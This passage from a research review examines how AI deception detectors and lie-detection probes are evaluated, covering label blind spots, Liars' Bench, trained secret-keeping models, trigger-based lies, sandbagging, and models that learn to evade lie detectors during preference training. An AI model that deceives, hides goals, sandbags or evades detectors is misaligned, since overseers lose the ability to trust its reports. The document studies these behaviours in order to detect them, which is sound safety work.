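Higher agreement with human labels would not show that a judge is more accurate, because a judge and a labeller who share an error agree on it. On dataset B, a judge with the labeller's blind spot agrees with the labeller 100% of the time (a kappa of 1), while a judge that catches every deception agrees 95% of the time (a kappa of 0.83). A team that picks the judge with the highest agreement would therefore pick the worse one. *SWE-DeceptionBench* chose its judge by agreement with human labels, and the two people who produced those labels initially agreed with each other on 92% of one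 kind of deception and 90% of another.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A judge needs a kappa of at least 0.70, and human annotators must reject no more than 15% of its "lie" verdicts. GPT-5.1 passed with a kappa of 0.815. The perfect judge on dataset B would fail, because the labeller would reject 500 of its 2,000 "lie" verdicts, or 25%. The annotators in that study could see the relevant policy facts, so they were less likely to miss a whole kind of lie, but the rule still penalises a judge for catching lies that annotators cannot recognise.

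Small samples can also miss rare kinds of deception. If one kind makes up 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 50 will contain none of it about 60% of the time, so even a person who could recognise it may never see an example.

Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. Asad and colleagues found that their judge and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on only 69.5% of responses, with a kappa of 0.39.

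### Why cases with a known answer are hard to find

A better test needs cases where the truth is known independently of the labeller. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough such cases of strategic deception, because labelling one requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

We can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from its behaviour. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, so many combinations of the two can explain one response. Its beliefs may also change with the prompt. People often catch each other lying when actions contradict words, but a model that only converses takes no separate actions to compare with its words.

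One of Smith and colleagues' examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. The summaries look the same either way, and Smith and colleagues would guess it was habit, given how narrow the training was.

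Role-play makes labels even less certain. In one prompt from Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether classified documents are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and calm face, then assured the President that everything was secure. The benchmark's procedure would label this dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The question itself may have prompted those answers, so they don't prove that Gemini treated the scene as fiction when it replied to the President.

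They consider five ways round these problems and think that each is useful but insufficient:

- Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false and ignore intent. Such statements are easier to elicit, but someone still has to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line spoken in character counts as false.
- They could take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works fairly well for current models. But every deceptive example will then contain deceptive words, so the test can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of those words.
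- They could train a known belief into a model, for instance with documents about a fictional world. The belief sometimes takes hold and sometimes doesn't, and checking it requires the same methods as checking any other model's beliefs.
- They could study agents at work, though such natural behaviour is at least as hard to label.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this may be true, but without strategic examples nobody can test it.

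These objections are strongest against claims about intent. A team that only wants to know whether a model said something it knew to be false can ignore motive, but still has to determine what the model knew.

### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, takes this narrower approach. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, describe it as 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models produced themselves. A response is a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. There are seven datasets:

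| Dataset | How the model lies |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Misjudges a true-or-false statement after an instruction to deceive |
| Insider trading | Misleads its manager about a trade based on inside information |
| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of its usual description of itself |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it otherwise gets right |
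| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question |
| Gender-Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to assume it |
| Soft-Trigger | Answers falsely when a trigger appears, after training to do so |

An AI judge that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it could not detect the lies in the knowledge reports. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer, and the transcript doesn't show whether it does. If that judge had labelled the benchmark, it would have labelled those lies honest because of this blind spot, and no benchmark score would have revealed the error.

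The same dataset shows how much test scores depend on the honest examples. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A rule that flags every denial, without using any activations, therefore gets an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues built one linear detector by contrasting the model's activations when it played characters who falsely deny knowledge with those when it played honest characters. The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.910, but it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials.

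They then compared 78 lies with 112 honest responses, all with the same wording, "I do not know the answer." The detector's AUROC fell to 0.712, which is within the range that random directions in the activations reach. A different detector, built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, scored 0.793 and beat the random directions. It also beat them on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma. This test controls only for wording, because the lies and the honest responses answer different questions.

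A detector that scores well on one kind of lie may do poorly on another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks on the instructed lies, using the models' text, word probabilities and activations. With the most data and access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. For Llama, the AUROC on harm-pressure choice was 0.49. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, more data kept raising the score on instructed lies while lowering the average score on the other kinds, so a team that tested only on instructed lies would have seen only the improvement.

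Some of that drop could come from bad labels. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key behind Llama's harm-pressure choices, and its answers conflicted with the labels on 13% of the responses marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. The checking model may be wrong in some cases. But even if all of those labels were wrong, a perfect detector would still score about 0.77, so label errors alone can't explain a result near 0.5.

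### Falsehoods told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues tested published probes on anti-factual personas, characters whose beliefs contradict established facts. They wrote 15 prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The characters also included a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character had about 100 yes-or-no questions that it would get wrong. Three models answered every question both in character and as a normal assistant, producing 8,916 responses. The first author checked the facts and the answers by hand.

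Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play apply to this definition too. Von Klinski and colleagues defend it on safety grounds, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it.

In the basic version of the test, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant." A detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore made a matched version, with both the true and the false answer after the persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column covers a separate test in which the true answer breaks an instruction and the false one obeys it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer is "(13)" and the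 false one is "[11]".

| What the probe's training data contrast | Basic version | Matched version | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
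| True and false facts, some contradicting an instruction (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All five probes look usable when tested only on the basic version. On the matched version, two of them rank true answers as more deceptive than false ones. The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt passes the matched version but fails almost completely when truth conflicts with an instruction.

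Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe's training data to remove these confusions, so its perfect score in the last column does not surprise them. Its result on the personas is better evidence. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests that set truth against another property, but scored 0.171 on the matched personas. The matched version also has a weakness, since the model wrote its true answers under a different prompt.

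The basic version in this study was misleading because its honest examples differed from the lies in an obvious way, not because of a problem with the labels. This can happen however good the labels are.

### A test that can expose a blind spot

Dataset B's team could collect 100 false denials from models it has trained to pursue a hidden goal, and 100 true denials in the same words from models without one. It would mix these into the labeller's normal work without revealing which are which. If the labeller marks all 200 as honest, its miss rate for this kind of deception is 100%. Comparing labellers with each other could not have shown this.

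The team then runs the detector on the same 200 transcripts and scores it against the known truth. The copying detector flags none of them, so it misses all 100 lies, and its recall on false denials of this kind is below 3% with 95% confidence. A detector that flags every denial would catch all 100 lies, so the true denials are needed to show that it can't tell the two apart.

Results need to be reported separately for each kind of deception. If false denials were 2% of all deceptions, a detector that missed all of them could still have 98% recall. A high AUROC can also hide failures. On Llama's knowledge reports, a standard probe trained by Al Zami and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Recall at a fixed threshold is more useful if the threshold is set correctly. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent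 error in how an earlier study had set its threshold, and correcting it cut recall from 96% to 73.2%.

Models trained to hide a goal may differ from ordinary models in ways unrelated to lying, and a detector could pick up on those differences. So the test should also include honest answers from the trained models. For example, Cooney and colleagues asked a model trained to conceal its belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. It knew neither, so its denials were honest.

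The evidence used to establish the truth should also differ from the evidence the detector uses. On Cooney and colleagues' models, a judge that read the same written reasoning they had used to verify the hidden beliefs had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the other three detectors had medians between 0.50 and 0.65. They acknowledge that the judge did better partly because they kept only cases where the belief was visible in that reasoning.

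Even a well-built test covers only the kinds of deception its designers thought to include. A detector that scores well on false denials of a hidden goal could still miss every false statement about tax.

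## Information that can correct a blind spot

To find out whether the 500 denials in dataset B are lies, a team needs evidence that would be different if the denials were honest. It can pay better-informed people to review transcripts, or build cases where it knows the truth in advance. Cheaper methods rely mostly on assumptions about how models represent truth.

### Random checks with trusted labels

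A trusted label is one obtained in a way that makes it correct even inside the blind spot. For instance, a reviewer judging a model's denial of a hidden goal might have records of what the developers trained the model to do. The simplest way to use such a reviewer is to have them check a random sample of the transcripts the labeller marked honest.

In dataset B, 500 of those 8,500 transcripts (5.9%) are deceptive, so 100 random checks would find about six hidden deceptions. Rarer kinds need many more checks. If a share $p$ of the transcripts marked honest are deceptive, the chance that $n$ checks find at least one is

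$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p = 0.1\%$, it takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden deception. If those checks find nothing, the 95% upper limit is still about 1,000 hidden deceptions per million transcripts, so a clean audit is weak reassurance.

These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every deception. A reviewer who recognises only half needs twice as many checks, and one who shares the labeller's blind spot will find none. When deception is rare, false accusations can also outnumber real finds. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of honest responses as deceptive would make about 30 false accusations in 3,000 checks and find about three real deceptions.

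When all 500 hidden deceptions had the wrong label, the two-feature probe with a penalty on its weights gave them an average score of 0.08. If the team finds six of them and corrects their labels, the average rises to only 0.09, because the other 494 labels are still wrong. If the team also removes those 494 examples from the training data, the average rises to 0.52. Removing all 500 without correcting any gave 0.49, so nearly all of the benefit comes from knowing which labels to stop using.

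To find those labels, someone has to notice that all six lies deny a hidden goal, and then check more such denials. If ten chosen at random are all false, the team can be 95% confident that at least 74% of these denials are false, and may decide to relabel them all. Clusters in the activations could suggest which groups to check. The trusted labels would then establish what a method like NoiseCluster has to infer without them.

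### Review directed by a detector

Cundy and Gleave, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a way to get more use out of a few trusted labels. They trained a lie detector on expensive, reliable labels, then used it to flag which of the remaining responses the expensive labellers should review. Cheap labellers reviewed the rest.

Cundy and Gleave studied preference learning, in which labellers choose the better of two responses and developers train a model to write more like the chosen ones. They set aside 5% of the 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive responses in DolusChat to train the detector, a logistic probe on the model's middle layer. They simulated both expensive labellers, who strongly preferred the truth, and cheap ones, who chose a lie over the truth 73% of the time when the detector had not flagged it.

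The outcome depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught while the labellers were working. An eight-billion-parameter model that learned from its own attempts lied in 8% of test responses after training with a 95% detection rate, and in 93% after training with a 57% rate. It had lied 22% of the time before any of this training, so training with the lower rate made it lie far more often. Most of the change happened at detection rates of roughly 70% to 75%. A second training method, which used only the existing pairs of responses, was less sensitive to the detection rate, and its model lied 15% of the time at a rate of 82%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a rate above 90%.

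They also compared random checks with directed review, in which people check the responses a detector flags. In one example, a tenth of 120,000 responses are lies. Finding 300 lies to train the detector takes about 3,000 random checks. The detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, so people must review another 15,000 responses. Checking the same total of 18,000 responses at random would catch only 15% of the lies. Directed review has less of an advantage when lies are common, because random checks then find many of them. When lies are very rare, the main difficulty is finding enough of them to train the detector. At one lie per 1,000 responses, finding 300 would take about 300,000 random checks.

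In their study of scaling trends, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a training detection rate of 99%, the share of responses that were deceptive and unflagged fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. They measured this with a fixed threshold instead of the one from training, and ran few experiments at the largest size. They also tried dropping the costly labellers once the detector was ready and rejecting every response it flagged, which did not significantly increase deception.

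The detector's false positive rate depended heavily on its training data. At a detection rate of 90%, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen models, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that changing the training data raised the false positive rate from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. In a batch of 9,000 honest responses, a false positive rate of 0.3% means 27 unnecessary reviews, and one of 67% means about 6,000.

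In these experiments the trusted labels covered the same kinds of deception that the detector later had to find. A team working on dataset B would get similar coverage from a random 5% sample, which would include about 25 false denials. If the team used a trusted sample that contained none, the detector might never flag a false denial, and the costly labellers, who review only flagged responses, would then never see one. The team could guard against this by spending part of the review budget on random unflagged responses.

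### Learning which labels to trust

A team can try to predict when its labeller is wrong instead of predicting deception. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this in *Trust Functions* for labels from a small language model. Using a dataset with known answers, they record the small model's activations as it finishes each answer and train a network to predict from those activations whether the answer is right. They then apply the network to a new dataset without known answers and train a larger model on only the labels that the network rates most likely to be right.

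On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the small model that supplied the labels was right 52.6% of the time. A larger model with 14 billion parameters scored 79.4% without further training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen labels from the small model, and 87.1% after training on the trusted ones. Training on correct answers gave almost the same score, 87.0%. Filtering made a bigger difference for a 13-billion-parameter model from another family, which scored 74.7% with unfiltered labels, 80.9% with trusted ones and 81.2% with correct ones. In mathematics and chess, results with trusted labels were also close to those with correct answers. The trust scores became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

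Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test their method on deception. For dataset B, the network would need data with known answers that include false denials this labeller got wrong. If those data contain only honest responses and visible deceptions, the labeller is right every time and the network has no errors to learn from. The labeller's activations would also need to contain something that distinguishes its errors, but when a judge model fails to detect that a denial is false, its activations may contain no sign of uncertainty. Human labellers have no recorded activations, so a team using them would have to find other features.

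If those conditions hold, even imperfect trust scores could be useful, because it can be enough to remove wrong labels without correcting them. With only two possible labels, a team could also reverse any label that is almost certainly wrong, although Uzunoğlu and colleagues only filter.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Labels that come from instructions to be honest or deceptive don't depend on anyone's ability to recognise lies. The best-known probe trained on such labels is from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the probe's training data leave out the last five tokens of each factual statement, so one statement ends at "The blue whale is the", before the text shows whether the claim is true.

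The probe transferred surprisingly well at first, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as detecting concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues got much weaker results when they built such probes for Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model. Probes built with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, and only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance.

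They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the facts for 2.5%. The single pair of instructions that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each test set raised it to 0.797. For lies told under pressure, instructions about that kind of dishonesty raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

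But they found the best match by trying every probe on correctly labelled test data, which a team with a blind spot does not have. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that knowing the kind of deception in advance is often enough. A team could therefore write instructions specifically for false denials, but only if it already suspected that its labeller missed them.

Correct labels of the right kind worked much better than any instructions. On nine of the ten sets, probes trained on part of the set's own correct labels reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest. Some of this performance may reflect quirks of each dataset, but it suggests that the activations contained the information and that the instructed lies were poor training data for finding it.

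One reason may be that these probes detect the instruction to lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive may have contained no lie, because the model answered correctly despite being told not to. For a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 on the real lies and 0.999 on the truthful responses labelled deceptive. A model that intends to deceive and fails might produce this pattern, but any model that has just read the word "lie" would produce it too.

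Transfer between kinds of deception was also erratic. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed false answers had an AUROC of only 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two kinds with the four-billion-parameter model, but its score on contradicted beliefs fell to 0.222 with the largest model. Training on several writing styles made the probes robust to new styles, with average AUROCs of about 0.98, but a new kind of lie can still defeat them. The paper leaves open whether any of its results apply to deception that the model was not instructed to produce.

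### Models with verified hidden beliefs

Training a model to keep a secret comes closer to uninstructed deception, because the transcript contains no instruction to lie. Dataset B's team could test its detector on the false denials these models give. The denials could also serve as trusted labels for training, provided that the models really hold the beliefs they deny.

To check this, Cooney and colleagues did more than read their models' written reasoning. They gave the models that were supposed to know the user's gender tasks that depended on gender without mentioning it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the past participle has a different ending for a woman. The two base models they used acted on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of such cases. On 94% of new problems, including problems disguised as interview puzzles, the models trained to underperform at mathematics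 reasoned about doing so. A model that had only memorised a denial would be unlikely to do this.

They trained three kinds of detector on prompted lies and tested them on prompted lies, on a model prompted to hide the user's gender, and on the models trained to keep secrets. The first was the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second used the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when asked whether it had lied. The third used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions after a possible lie. The table shows balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing.

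| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Secret about gender, from a prompt | Secrets from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed statements | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Probe on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Two of the detectors failed even when the secret came from a prompt, so the new kind of lie was enough to defeat them. The "Did you lie?" probe handled the new kind of lie but got worse when the secret came from training. A team therefore has to consider both the kind of lie and the source of the secret, because a detector that handles a change in one may not handle a change in the other.

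The scores partly reflect badly placed thresholds. Both probes still reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, down from 0.91 and 0.87, so they retained some ability to rank lies above honest answers. Detection of prompted lies improved with model capability across 31 models, but Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this holds for trained lies.

All three detectors learned from prompted lies, so these experiments do not show how well a detector would do if it learned from the trained secrets. Cooney and colleagues suggest training on a diverse set of models with trained secrets. This seems promising, because correct labels from the deceptive cases helped the probes so much in the game with allies and rivals. But these models may be easier to catch than real deceptive models. They were trained to copy behaviour that a prompt had first produced, so their lies may still resemble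 prompted lies, and all of them came from two closely related base models. The verification also excludes any secret that a model keeps out of its written reasoning.

### Learning from easy cases or without labels

Two other approaches try to do without correct labels on the difficult cases. Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels for cases that people can judge, in the hope that the same detector will work on cases they can't. Unsupervised elicitation works without labels, by looking for a pattern in the model's activations or predictions that has the properties truth should have.

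Contrast-consistent search is a well-known example of the second approach. It puts each claim to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a probe to give the two versions scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two scores add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. A probe for truth makes both terms zero. So does a probe that predicts what the labeller would say, if the labeller always accepts one version and rejects the other. The method works only if truth is the most prominent feature that fits this pattern.

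*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches under conditions that earlier benchmarks had mostly avoided. No technique consistently did well.

Their first test added a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Each school mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model. In a set of political statements, the researchers asked for factual accuracy, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better. In a test of whether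 news-site comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

This matters for blind spots because the labeller's likely opinion may be just as prominent in the activations. The character's agreement in the mathematics test is a crude version of that opinion.

The second test used training sets with few or no bad examples, as is usual when deception is rare. The task was to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method except easy-to-hard training exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which was trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an eight-billion-parameter model. Results on the mathematics problems were less consistent. Unsupervised probes did worse than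 usual when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every one was wrong.

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgments that have no agreed correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Several methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but all were about as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. A deception detector with this fault would give confident verdicts on transcripts where it is unclear what the model believed.

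Averaging many probes, or combining easy labels with an unsupervised loss, helped in some tests but did not solve the problem. The experiments left out methods that retrain the whole model, and some of the datasets were artificial. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, because teams turn to these methods when they have no correct labels to test them with.

In dataset B, the team would use the visible deceptions as the easy cases and leave the denials out of the training data, as in the two-feature example. But the team would already have to know that the labeller cannot judge denials. Otherwise the 500 denials would stay in the training data, labelled as honest.

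### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on flawed feedback but tells it about the flaws. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator who judged it. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, in the hope that the model will adjust its behaviour to suit that evaluator.

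In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on political articles, each labelled with its progressive or conservative slant. They then asked for new articles under the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The shuffled result shows that the improvement depended on the labels matching the articles. However, the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the biased articles.

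The other experiment concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. Its reward for agreeing with a wrong answer depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated as a percentage between 50 and 150. When the test prompt gave a suggestibility of zero, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without such descriptions. The method worked well in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three.

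This test was more favourable than dataset B would be, because its training data included evaluators who rewarded accuracy. For any suggestibility below 100%, rejecting a wrong answer received a higher reward than accepting it. In dataset B, no evaluator marks a false denial as deceptive. A detector trained on it would have to predict how a better-informed evaluator would judge a denial using only the description and what the underlying language model had already learned.

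Harris and colleagues present their two experiments as small demonstrations, and neither involves a deception detector. Applying the method to deception detection would require a language model as the detector, since a linear probe cannot use a written description. The team training the detector could describe the labeller as "a reader who saw only the transcript" and then ask for the verdict of someone who also knew the model's goals. The team would not need to have identified the blind spot, but the detector would still need some way to tell true denials from false ones.

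### How the sources compare

Only random checks give a calculable chance of finding a kind of deception nobody had thought of, and only if the reviewer would recognise it. The other methods extend information the team already has, so the blind spots they leave depend on where that information came from.

| Source of information | What it adds | Main assumption | What it can leave uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
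| Random trusted checks | Correct labels for a random sample | The reviewer can recognise what the labeller missed | Kinds too rare to appear in the sample |
| Detector-directed review | Correct labels for flagged responses | The detector's training data cover the relevant kinds | Kinds the detector does not flag |
| Trust functions | An estimate of which labels are wrong | The labeller makes similar errors on data with known answers | Errors that those data do not contain |
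| Instructed lies | Cheap labels that need no judge | Instructed and uninstructed lies look alike in the activations | Lies with a different internal pattern |
| Belief-verified models | Known lies that the final answer does not reveal | Lies from researchers' training resemble other lies | Secrets that never appear in written reasoning |
| Easy-to-hard training | Correct labels for easy cases | The same feature marks easy and hard cases | Hard cases where another feature is stronger |
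| Unsupervised elicitation | A pattern that truth should fit | Truth is the most prominent feature that fits it | Cases where the labeller's opinion fits as well |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | A description of the evaluator | The model can predict a better evaluator's verdict | Deception the model cannot recognise either |
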